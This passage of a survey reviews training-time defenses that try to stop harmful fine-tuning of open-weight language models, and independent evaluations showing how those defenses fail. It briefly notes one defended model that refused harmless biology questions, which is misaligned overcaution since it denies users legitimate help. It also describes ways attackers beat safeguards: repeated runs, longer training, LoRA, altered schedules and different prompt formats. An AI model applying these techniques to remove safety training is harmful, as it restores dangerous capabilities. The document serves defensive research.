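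A hostile customer can choose data that the safe examples don't cover, include more harmful examples, or train for longer. The provider's best response is to combine defenses. Huang and colleagues tested data screening and Lisa, separately and together, on fine-tuning data that was 10% to 100% harmful. The average harmful score was 45.9 with no defense, 39.1 with screening alone, 39.9 with Lisa alone, and 34.2 with both. Lisa also worked better on a model that had first received Vaccine's modified safety training.

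Hsu's team warned that someone who knew how Safe LoRA worked might find a way around it. Lee's team tested a similar correction against attackers who had adapted to this kind of repair, and it did no better than shrinking the whole update by the same amount. Removing the two largest components restored none of the model's refusals when the attacker had prepared for it. These attackers controlled the training procedure, so they had more power than a customer who can only upload examples. A service that accepts finished LoRA updates, however, would face the full attack.

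These defenses can't stop someone who has the model's weights, because whoever runs the fine-tuning must choose to apply them. Releasing a repaired model doesn't help, since anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it again and skip the repair. To make harmful fine-tuning harder, a developer has to change the model before releasing it.

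## Defenses trained into the model before others can fine-tune it

Because an alignment-stage defense is part of safety training, the protection is distributed with the weights, and a hosting provider can apply it once instead of on every customer's job. The drawback is that the developer has to prepare for fine-tuning on data it hasn't seen. Most of these methods simulate part of an attack during safety training and adjust the weights to limit the damage. They differ in what they simulate and in their definition of damage.

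### Self-destructing models

The idea of training such defenses into a model dates from 2022, a year before the experiments that drew wide attention to the problem. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) proposed "task blocking", which means training a model so that it stays useful for its intended tasks but gives an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They assumed that the weights of capable models would eventually become public, through release or leaks. Meta had restricted access to LLaMA, for example, but copies soon appeared on BitTorrent.

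They define the head start as

Eₙ(θ) = max_f M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max_f M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

- θ stands for the released model's weights, and θʳ for random weights that have had no training.
- Dₙ is a set of n examples of the harmful task.
- f is a way of fine-tuning, and max_f means that the attacker tries many and keeps the best.
- M measures how well the result performs the harmful task.

If Eₙ is zero or less, the model gives the attacker no advantage over training one from scratch. Henderson and colleagues defined a similar measure for the amount of computing required but tested only Eₙ.

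Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats two steps:

1. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps and records the harmful loss after each.
2. It returns to the original weights and adjusts them to lower ℓ_d(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ ℓ_h(θₖ).

Here ℓ_d is the loss on the desired task, ℓ_h is the loss on the harmful task, and θₖ is the copy's weights after k steps of the simulated attack. The minus sign makes training favor starting weights from which the attack works poorly. Researchers normally use this kind of training, called meta-learning, for the opposite purpose, to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. MLAC also trains the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer, so that the defense isn't trained against a weak attack.

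The researchers ran a small test on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession while being bad at learning to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" because, with the original pronouns, even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples, so a pretrained model had almost no head start for the defense to remove.

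The defended model learned to identify gender no better than an untrained one at any dataset size. The simulated attacks had lasted only 16 steps, while the test attackers could train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings. An older method that amounts to MLAC without the simulated steps gave no visible protection, which is good evidence that simulating attacks mattered.

Henderson and colleagues' method required the developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. They left open whether the method would work on larger models or related datasets, and whether the model could still learn harmless tasks that were not part of the defense. Blocking one yes-or-no classification task is also much easier than stopping a chat model from answering any dangerous question.

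### Vaccine and shifts in activations

Vaccine, the Georgia Tech group's defense from February 2024, needs no harmful answers and simulates no fine-tuning. The group had noticed that after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a model's activations on its old safety examples moved away from where they had been, and moved further when more of the data was harmful. Huang and colleagues suspected that this drift was what broke the refusals. They therefore trained the model to give safe answers even when something disturbs its activations:

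min_w max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

- w stands for the model's weights.
- xᵢ is one of N harmful requests, and yᵢ is its safe answer.
- ε is a disturbance added to the activations in every layer. Its total size can't exceed ρ.
- L is the loss on the safe answer when the disturbance is present.

The inner maximum finds the disturbance that does the most harm to the safe answer, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so Vaccine uses an approximation. It computes gₗ, the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's activations, and sets

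εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the size of the gradients from all layers together. It then runs the model again with this disturbance in place and updates the weights. The two runs double the time for each training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on Llama 2 7B. *Targeted Vaccine (2024)* disturbs only selected layers in order to save memory.

In one comparison, using the worst-case disturbance instead of random noise lowered the harmful score by 7 points and raised accuracy by almost 20 points. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2, but it also lowered accuracy on the customer's task from 94.4% to 89.0%.

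Vaccine's gains were modest and depended on the task. It lowered the harmful score by 13.8 points when the customer's data was general instructions, but by only 3.4 when it was math problems. One likely reason is that Vaccine protects against any disturbance of a given size, while harmful fine-tuning pushes the weights in a particular direction for as long as the attacker likes. A defender with harmful examples could estimate that direction.

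### RepNoise and the activations of harmful text

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, used harmful examples to go after the model's knowledge instead of its refusals. Their method, RepNoise, tries to scramble the internal representation of harmful text that safety training leaves intact. They designed it for released weights, and it minimizes

ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

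- ℓ_stability is the loss on harmless examples, which keeps the model useful.
- ℓ_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise.
- ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it.
- α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

Raising the loss on harmful answers was already a known technique, so the noise term was RepNoise's main addition. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and measured harm as a classifier's average score, from 0 to 1. After this attack, the model scored 0.74 with no defense, about the same with Vaccine, 0.70 with RepNoise without the noise term, and 0.12 with the full RepNoise. Across two dataset sizes and three learning rates, the score with RepNoise never exceeded 0.13.

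RepNoise seems to depend on changing the whole model. It spread the weight changes throughout the layers, whereas training without the noise term changed mostly the last ones. When the researchers froze the first ten layers during RepNoise training, the attack succeeded almost as well as it had on the undefended model, with a score of 0.73.

RepNoise also did well on the other immunization conditions, which the same group had proposed. The defended model's MMLU score fell only from 46% to 45%. It learned to turn descriptions of video games into structured data as well as the original model did, whereas the group's earlier defense had made that task impossible to learn. The researchers also left each of five categories of harm out of the defense in turn, and the model still resisted attacks that used the missing category.

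However, those categories still came from BeaverTails. The defense could fail when the attack used Qi and colleagues' harmful requests instead, and protection against dangerous questions did not carry over to toxic text. Rosati and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and more data could defeat the defense. It needs a safe and an unsafe answer to each harmful request, which makes the data more expensive to collect. Its results are also sensitive to the defender's settings.

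### TAR and simulated attacks

RepNoise changes what an attacker starts with but never checks what happens when someone trains the result. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, returned to Henderson's approach and simulated the fine-tuning itself, now on Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), begins with an ordinary safeguard that fine-tuning could easily remove. It then trains the model to minimize

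λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack.
- E is the average over a collection of simulated attacks.
- D_TR is text from the dangerous subject, and D_retain is ordinary text.
- L_TR is high when the attack has succeeded.
- L_retain is high when the model has become worse at ordinary text or when its activations on that text have changed.
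- λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between resistance and general ability.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. MLAC had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did something similar, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell, so the defense delayed the attacker only briefly.

The researchers had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which makes the output useless. TAR trains the model to keep its entropy on dangerous text high throughout the simulated attack. To teach refusals instead of removing knowledge, they used a different loss that rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

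This method takes much more computation than Vaccine. Each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, and the main training ran for 750 rounds, or about 48,000 simulated steps for each dangerous subject. The team saved time by measuring L_TR at many points along one attack instead of running separate attacks of different lengths. To simplify the gradient calculation, they also applied the gradient from the attacked weights directly to the original ones. Even with these shortcuts, training an 8-billion-parameter model took eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 GPUs.

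#### Testing against 26 attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons. Guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity, which lasted 500 steps by default, and 24 for each of the other two subjects.

The table shows results from a revised version of the paper. The researchers had found that their ordinary text contained a lot of the dangerous material, and that a software bug had made their tests reuse data orders from training. They then cleaned the data and trained new models.

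| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best other method after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

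Fine-tuning restored most of the biosecurity knowledge that the other methods had suppressed, but very little of what TAR had suppressed. The model defended with TAR could still learn harmless subjects. Training it on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its biosecurity score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points, averaged over the three subjects. Few developers would accept this loss in a product that competes with undefended models. TAR was also much less successful at protecting refusals. After attacks, models defended with TAR complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. The defense also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

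The 26 attacks were a much harder test than earlier defenses had faced, but they were not independent of the defense. The team added some of them after seeing them break early versions of TAR, and then included a short version of one in the training. Including it cut the biosecurity score after that kind of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. The result is encouraging only for developers who find a weakness before release.

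Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods, and against learning rates unlike those in its training. At 1,000 fine-tuning steps, its resistance varied with the order of the attacker's data. Applying TAR to larger models would take even more computation. The team tested only supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. Resisting an attack also left the model with poor general ability, so an honest user whose data accidentally included some of the dangerous material could end up with a damaged model. They concluded that tamper resistance increases the initial effort needed for misuse but that attackers can eventually get around it.

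### Booster and the first harmful step

A month after TAR, the Georgia Tech group released a much cheaper method for hosted services that simulates only one step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimize

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

- w stands for the model's weights.
- f is the loss on harmful requests with safe answers.
- h is the loss on harmful requests with harmful answers.
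- ∇h(w) is the gradient of the harmful loss. Dividing it by its size, ‖∇h(w)‖, leaves only its direction.
- α is the length of the simulated step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The part in square brackets is the amount by which one harmful step lowers the harmful loss. Booster tries to keep this amount small, but unlike RepNoise, it doesn't try to make the harmful loss itself high. The group had tried to raise the harmful loss in a version closer to TAR, but training became unstable and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

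In the group's usual experiment, with Llama 2 7B, sentiment data and a harmful ratio of 0.1, Booster lowered the harmful score after fine-tuning from 33.7 to 8.3, while Vaccine lowered it to 28.3 and RepNoise to 32.1. Accuracy with Booster stayed at 93%. The protection weakened as the attack grew. At a ratio of 0.2, Booster's score was 25.5. At a ratio of 0.1 but with 2,500 examples instead of 1,000, its score was 50.9, compared with 75.3 for ordinary safety training.

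The penalty needs only a little harmful data. With 50 harmful examples for the simulated step, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 5.1, about as good as with 5,000, but with 20 it was 54.0. Choosing the settings takes more care. Increasing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, far worse than with no penalty.

Huang and colleagues also measured what each method costs the developer:

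| Safety training | Uses harmful answers | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.54 hours | 49 GB |
| Vaccine | No | 1.06 hours | 51 GB |
| Booster | Yes | 1.86 hours | 58 GB |
| RepNoise | Yes | 2.69 hours | 72 GB |

A hosting provider can also combine Booster with a defense that acts during fine-tuning, such as Lisa. On math problems, the average harmful score was 11.5 with Booster alone, 10.4 with Lisa alone, and 1.9 with both. Accuracy was 13.8% with both, compared with 12.0% for Lisa alone and 18.1% for Booster alone.

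### What one simulated step can guarantee

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show what Booster's penalty covers. Let h(w) be the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of a harmful answer. Safety training leaves the model at w = 0, where h = 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% per token. Each step of an attack moves w by 0.1 in the direction that lowers h. Suppose that the harmful loss could have either of two shapes:

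- Steady slope: h(w) = 4 − 0.1w
- Hidden drop: h(w) = 4 − 0.1w up to w = 1, then h(w) = 3.9 − 0.4(w − 1)

In both cases, the first step lowers the loss from 4 to 3.99, so Booster's penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 0.01. If ordinary safety training had left the hidden-drop model at w = 1, the first step would have lowered its loss by 0.04. Minimizing the penalty would have favored moving the model to w = 0, which cuts the progress of the first harmful step by three-quarters.

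The penalty has no term for any later step:

| Steps of the attack | Harmful loss, steady slope | Harmful loss, hidden drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 64 | 3.36 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.30 |

After 100 steps, the steady-slope model gives each harmful token a probability of about 5%, while the hidden-drop model gives it 74%. Booster's objective has the same value for both models, so minimizing it does not favor the safe one.

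In ordinary training, steps are shorter where the slope is gentler, so the attacker takes longer to reach the same point. If each step is half the slope, the attacker needs 20 steps to cross the gentle part of the hidden-drop curve and 45 more to reach a loss of 0.3. An attacker starting at w = 1 would need only the last 45, so the defense adds 20 steps. If the attacker doubles the learning rate, the defense adds only 10.

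Simulating 64 steps, as TAR does, would reveal this drop, but not one that begins at step 65. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks made models resist for longer, and that 64 steps in training often protected a model for 500 steps in testing. This is an experimental result, and the training objective doesn't guarantee it. A real model also has billions of weights, so an attacker with different data can move them in directions the defender never simulated.

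### Collapse traps

By 2025, some researchers had switched from trying to keep a model safe through a long attack to trying to make the attack ruin the model. Models trained with TAR already tended to lose general ability when they resisted an attack, and collapse traps are designed to cause this loss.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing harmful knowledge can't be enough if the model remains good at learning. They attacked RepNoise and another method of this kind with 500 harmful examples. Both held up at first, but after about 400 steps they were nearly as harmful as an undefended model. Their own method plants a trap during safety training by minimizing

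ℓ(θ; D_alignment) + λ ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; D_harmful); D_general)

The first term is the ordinary loss on safe and helpful answers. The second simulates one harmful step of size α, as Booster does, but then measures something different. For a conversation with prompt x and answer y, the collapse loss is

ℓ_collapse = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log p(e | x, y₍<t₎)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, y₍<t₎ is the part before token t, and e is a fixed token, such as the word "error". This loss is low when the model predicts e everywhere, whatever the conversation is about. CTRAP thus looks for weights at which the model behaves normally but from which a harmful step leads towards endless repetition of one word. The Booster team had met this kind of collapse as a nuisance, and here it becomes the defense.

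CTRAP used 5,000 examples each of safe answers, harmful answers and ordinary helpful conversations. Yi and colleagues report better protection than earlier methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and normal performance after harmless fine-tuning. They also report that the collapse loss rose sharply during harmful fine-tuning and take this as a sign that the trap worked, which is puzzling because, by their own formula, a collapsed model should have a low collapse loss.

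SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, creates a trap without simulating a full attack step or choosing a particular form of collapse. It compares two gradients: gₐ, for the loss on harmful answers, and g_b, for the loss on ordinary ones. A small harmful step of size η changes the ordinary loss, L_b, as follows:

L_b(θ − ηgₐ) ≈ L_b(θ) − η gₐ·g_b

If the gradients point in opposite directions, their product gₐ·g_b is negative, and the harmful step makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimize

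L_ul + α L_up + β sim(gₐ, g_b)

- sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed.
- L_ul is the negative of the loss on harmful answers, so minimizing it makes those answers less likely.
- L_up is the loss on refusals to the same harmful requests.
- α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

L_ul makes harmful answers less likely at the start, because a short attack might otherwise succeed before the damage builds up. The attacker then needs more steps, each of which should do further damage. Minimizing the similarity directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so the researchers estimate the result from gradients at slightly shifted weights.

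SEAM training takes 500 steps and uses about 4,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, plus 4,000 ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights and chooses the training settings. They report that their models stayed close to harmless under weak attacks and became unusable under strong ones.

The guarantee still holds only near the weights the developer releases. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and benign data oppose each other at those weights, and CTRAP checks the result of a single fine-tuning step. The gradients change as an attacker keeps training, and neither objective controls them after a hundred steps.

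A trap could also harm honest users. Yi and colleagues found that a mix of harmful and harmless data also triggered CTRAP, though more gradually, so a customer who uploads some harmful data by accident could pay for a fine-tuning job and get back a damaged model. A hosting provider could screen the data and repeat the job, but someone working with a downloaded model might not know why it had failed.

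### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Researchers were still developving the simpler methods in September 2026. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine and Booster in a single training step. Their method, VaccineBooster, updates the weights using

g = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the gradient on safe answers with Vaccine's disturbance in place, g_h is the gradient on harmful answers, and g̃_h is that same gradient after one simulated harmful step. The last two terms are the approximation Booster already used for its penalty. Each update takes about four times as much computation as ordinary safety training.

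The Booster paper had already tried this combination in 2024 with 500 safety examples and found an average harmful score of 41.2, compared with 45.1 for Booster and 62.1 for Vaccine. Akram and colleagues added separate measurements of how often the model refuses and how harmful its answers are. They trained three versions of Llama 2 7B, each with a different type of safety training, then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples and asked it ten harmful questions. Before this fine-tuning, all three versions refused every question.

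| Defense | Refusals after attack | OpenAI moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues suggest that the Vaccine component mainly makes answers less harmful, while the Booster component mainly preserves refusals. The evidence for this is weak. The test had ten questions, so each refusal changes the rate by 10 percentage points, and when they repeated the VaccineBooster run with identical settings, the refusal rate was 40% instead of 20%. They acknowledge that the difference between 50% and 20% isn't statistically significant. They also didn't test a model with ordinary safety training, so the results can't show how much any of the three defenses helped.

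## What independent tests of the defenses found

Most of the evidence that developers can train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning came from the people who designed the defenses. Outside researchers began publishing their own tests in December 2024. The defenses often held against the attacks their designers had used, but usually failed when the testers repeated a run, searched for better training settings or trained for longer.

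### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, because both teams of developers had clearly stated which attackers they meant to stop. They tested the defended models those teams had released and used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defenses were designed to withstand.

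RepNoise's developers had found that a defended Llama 2 chat model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. An early version of the TAR paper had reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and good average results against 28 attacks.

Fine-tuning software normally shuffles the training examples, so two runs with the same settings produce slightly different models. RepNoise's test code had kept the examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one after the same attack.

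They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR's biosecurity model. In the original tests, two had left the model's score on dangerous biology questions near 25%, the level expected from guessing, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the retest, the best of five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the score of the original Llama 3 model. The bug had made TAR's own tests reuse data orders from training, which would help explain why new orders worked better.

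The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were real but lucky. An attacker can repeat a run many times and use the best result. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, for example, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one success.

The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced both teams' own fine-tuning code with a widely used public library, and RepNoise then gave no protection. RepNoise's original code had trained the attacked model partly on padding, the filler that makes short examples as long as the others, which probably weakened the attack. About 75% of RepNoise's test questions had also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack, so the original test could show little about whether the defense worked on unfamiliar questions.

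TAR failed, apparently because it had made training unstable more than it had made dangerous knowledge hard to relearn. In the attacks it resisted best, the first few steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspected that these steps damaged the model too badly for it to recover the knowledge. When they changed the training schedule slightly to keep the early steps stable, the loss fell smoothly and the attack restored most of the knowledge every time.

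#### Hidden knowledge

In some cases the knowledge was available without any fine-tuning. The biology test usually compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer letters A to D. The first released TAR model scored about 25% this way. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or a person find the answer in the model's full reply, the model scored above 45%. A second version no longer had this weakness but was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

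Unrelated training data could also restore what the defenses had supposedly removed. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful content made it answer many harmful questions again. The TAR model regained much of its biosecurity score after fine-tuning on the ordinary text that its developers had used to preserve general ability. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a model had really lost knowledge, training on data without that knowledge couldn't restore it. The TAR result may be weaker evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, since TAR's developers reported that their ordinary text had originally contained a lot of the dangerous material.

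#### How to test a defense

Reporting an average had made TAR look stronger than it was. Of the 28 attacks in the early version of the paper, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both largely succeeded, as TAR's developers had reported. Those two had only 7% of the weight in the average, even though an attacker would choose one of them.

Qi and colleagues therefore recommend running each attack with well-tested public software, repeating it with different random seeds, and reporting the worst result. They also recommend checking for side effects on a wide range of safety and ability tests. They say researchers shouldn't claim that a model has unlearned something until they have tried other prompt formats and fine-tuning on unrelated data. If a defense can't withstand every kind of fine-tuning, they recommend that its developers specify which kinds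 it does withstand.

This study covered only two defenses and acknowledges that both might be improved. It also didn't provide a standard test for other defenses.

### Searching for the worst case

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built such a test and applied it to 21 open-weight models. Most had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and five were defended versions of the Llama 3 8B chat model, including one trained with TAR. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Most were forms of fine-tuning, both harmful and benign, and one altered the model's internal calculations while it ran.

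For each pair of model and attack, a search program ran 40 trials, using earlier results to choose later settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. The researchers kept the most harmful result for each pair, as an attacker would.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores high only if the model complies and the answer is specific and convincing, so StrongREJECT is a stricter measure than counting refusals.

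A search that maximizes only the harmfulness of a model's answers can select a badly damaged model. When Hossain and colleagues maximized only the StrongREJECT score, one attack on Qwen3 8B cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 59% to 18%. Such a model may give long, confident answers to dangerous questions, but the answers are unlikely to be much use. The researchers therefore counted a trial only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, which for Qwen3 8B is about 53%.

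The limit also makes the test fairer to collapse traps, which are defenses that try to ruin a model during harmful fine-tuning. If a trap works, the attacker gets either a harmless model or a useless one, and the test counts neither as a successful attack.

Even with this limit, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on every one of the 21 models. The worst-case scores for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of this loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attack on the TAR model only had to preserve its already reduced ability.

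The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, using the settings each defense's developers recommended. Booster and three others changed the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on two of the models. Targeted Vaccine and one other defense cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the models' average scores after malicious attacks were still at least 0.70. TAR helped slightly on one model, lowering the average from 0.85 to 0.79, and didn't help on the other two.

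Larger models were no safer. In a smaller search using 64 harmful examples, scores reached 0.86 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion, neither of which had a special defense.

Keeping the best of 40 trials inflates the scores a little, since some trials will score high by chance. This effect is too small to explain such high scores, and an attacker would also keep the best trial. A bigger limitation is that Hossain and colleagues tested only defenses that try to preserve refusals, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge to begin with.

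Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and SEAM, two safeguards against fine-tuning, also failed against changes that need no fine-tuning.

### Training for longer

While TamperBench searched for the best attack, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) kept the attack the same and ran it for longer. This separates the effect of training time from the effects of a better optimizer or cleverly chosen data.

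Researchers reviewed 15 defenses and tested six of them on four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. The six were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, VAA, SDD and an adapted version of a method for removing dangerous knowledge. VAA emphasizes the kinds of safety examples that a model handles worst, and trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly. SDD teaches a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text.

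The researchers fine-tuned every model, defended or undefended, three times on 9,000 harmful examples, each time with a different learning rate. Each run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and they measured harm and ability at 21 points along the way.

The 72 defended runs covered every combination of six defenses, four models and three learning rates. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520.

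The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because most of the defended models started with scores near zero, which could hardly fall, and a rise of 0.022 is trivial. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. After three epochs on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528, so the defenses had made almost no difference.

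The table shows four other runs at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average share of correct answers on four standard tests.

| Model and defense | StrongREJECT score at end | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| Zephyr, VAA | At most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

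The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, making the model both more harmful and more capable. Under CTRAP, the model lost some ability, but much less than in the collapse its designers intended. VAA did better. On Qwen3, the harmfulness score peaked at 0.363, then fell as the model lost nearly half its ability and ended up close to random guessing on a four-option test. On Zephyr, VAA kept the model safe throughout fine-tuning at all three learning rates.

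VAA succeeded on Zephyr, but the defended model started with an ability of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. A developer who released it would be giving every user a much weaker model. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack lasted only three epochs, so they can't tell whether VAA would have withstood a longer one.

They ran each combination only once, with one dataset, and didn't test any defense of RepNoise's type. They measured the models' ability but set no minimum, so the 72 runs include some that produced models an attacker wouldn't want. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a short test, but weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could get a useful harmful model despite each defense.

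Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers had learned the same lesson years earlier. Zloczower and colleagues cite their advice to check that doubling the number of steps in an attack doesn't make it more successful, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 1,000. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, includes a similar check in its main measure of resistance by monitoring the model throughout fine-tuning.

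### Defenses fitted to a limited attacker

The defenses failed in different ways but shared a weakness. During safety training, the developer has to approximate the future attack in a form simple enough to compute. The resulting defense protects against that simplified attack, but someone who has the weights can attack differently.

Zloczower and colleagues found four kinds of simplification among the 15 defenses they reviewed.

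| What the training protects | Examples | What can happen after release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, when a disturbance of limited size affects the model | Vaccine, VAA | Further training changes the model by more than the limit |
| Scrambled representations of harmful text | RepNoise | Fine-tuning makes the representations usable again |
| The outcome of a short simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP | The attack lasts longer or takes a different path |
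| A link between learning harmful answers and losing ability | SEAM, SDD | The link weakens as the weights change |

The obvious response is to train the defense against longer and more varied attacks, as TAR's developers did. This helps, but the developer has to choose the length of the simulated attack before release, and the attacker can then choose a longer one. The developer also has to do more work, simulating many attacks during training, while the attacker has to succeed only once.

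A defense may still work outside the conditions it was trained for, and TAR often withstood longer attacks than those simulated in its training. But its training objective didn't guarantee this, so some researchers have looked for a property of the released model that would guarantee slow fine-tuning.

### Slowing gradient descent

The most developed attempt relies on the shape of the loss. Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and the harmful loss is

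h(x, y) = ½(σ_max x² + σ_min y²)

The attacker wants to reach x = 0 and y = 0, where the loss is lowest. σ_max and σ_min measure the curvature of the loss. If σ_max is much larger than σ_min, the loss forms a long, narrow valley that is steep in the x direction and nearly level in the y direction.

With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ησ_max) and y by (1 − ησ_min). If η is greater than 2/σ_max, x gets larger at every step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore forces the attacker to use a small learning rate, and a small learning rate makes progress in the gentle direction slow. The best compromise is η = 2/(σ_max + σ_min), which shrinks the distance to the minimum at every step by a factor of

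(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = σ_max/σ_min

The ratio κ is the condition number. When κ is 10, each step multiplies the distance by about 0.82, so removing 99% of it takes about 23 steps. When κ is 1,000, the factor is 0.998 and the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps. A developer who could raise κ only for harmful data would slow down only harmful fine-tuning.

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a definition. They call a model immunized if κ for the harmful task is much higher when an attacker builds on the model's features than when the attacker starts from the raw data. For the model's intended task, κ must be no higher with the model's features than with the raw data, and the model must still perform well on it. Their training method adds one term that raises κ for the harmful task and another that lowers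 it for the intended one.

Their mathematical results cover only linear models and an attacker who trains a single new layer on top of the frozen model. They also tested the method on image classifiers, where it remained effective even though the theory no longer applied. In the theory, whether a model can satisfy the definition depends on how much the harmful data and the ordinary data differ in the directions along which they vary most. If these directions are identical, no model can have a high κ for one dataset and a low κ for the other. This could be a serious obstacle for language models, because dangerous chemistry, for example, has a lot in common with ordinary chemistry.

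#### SpecDef

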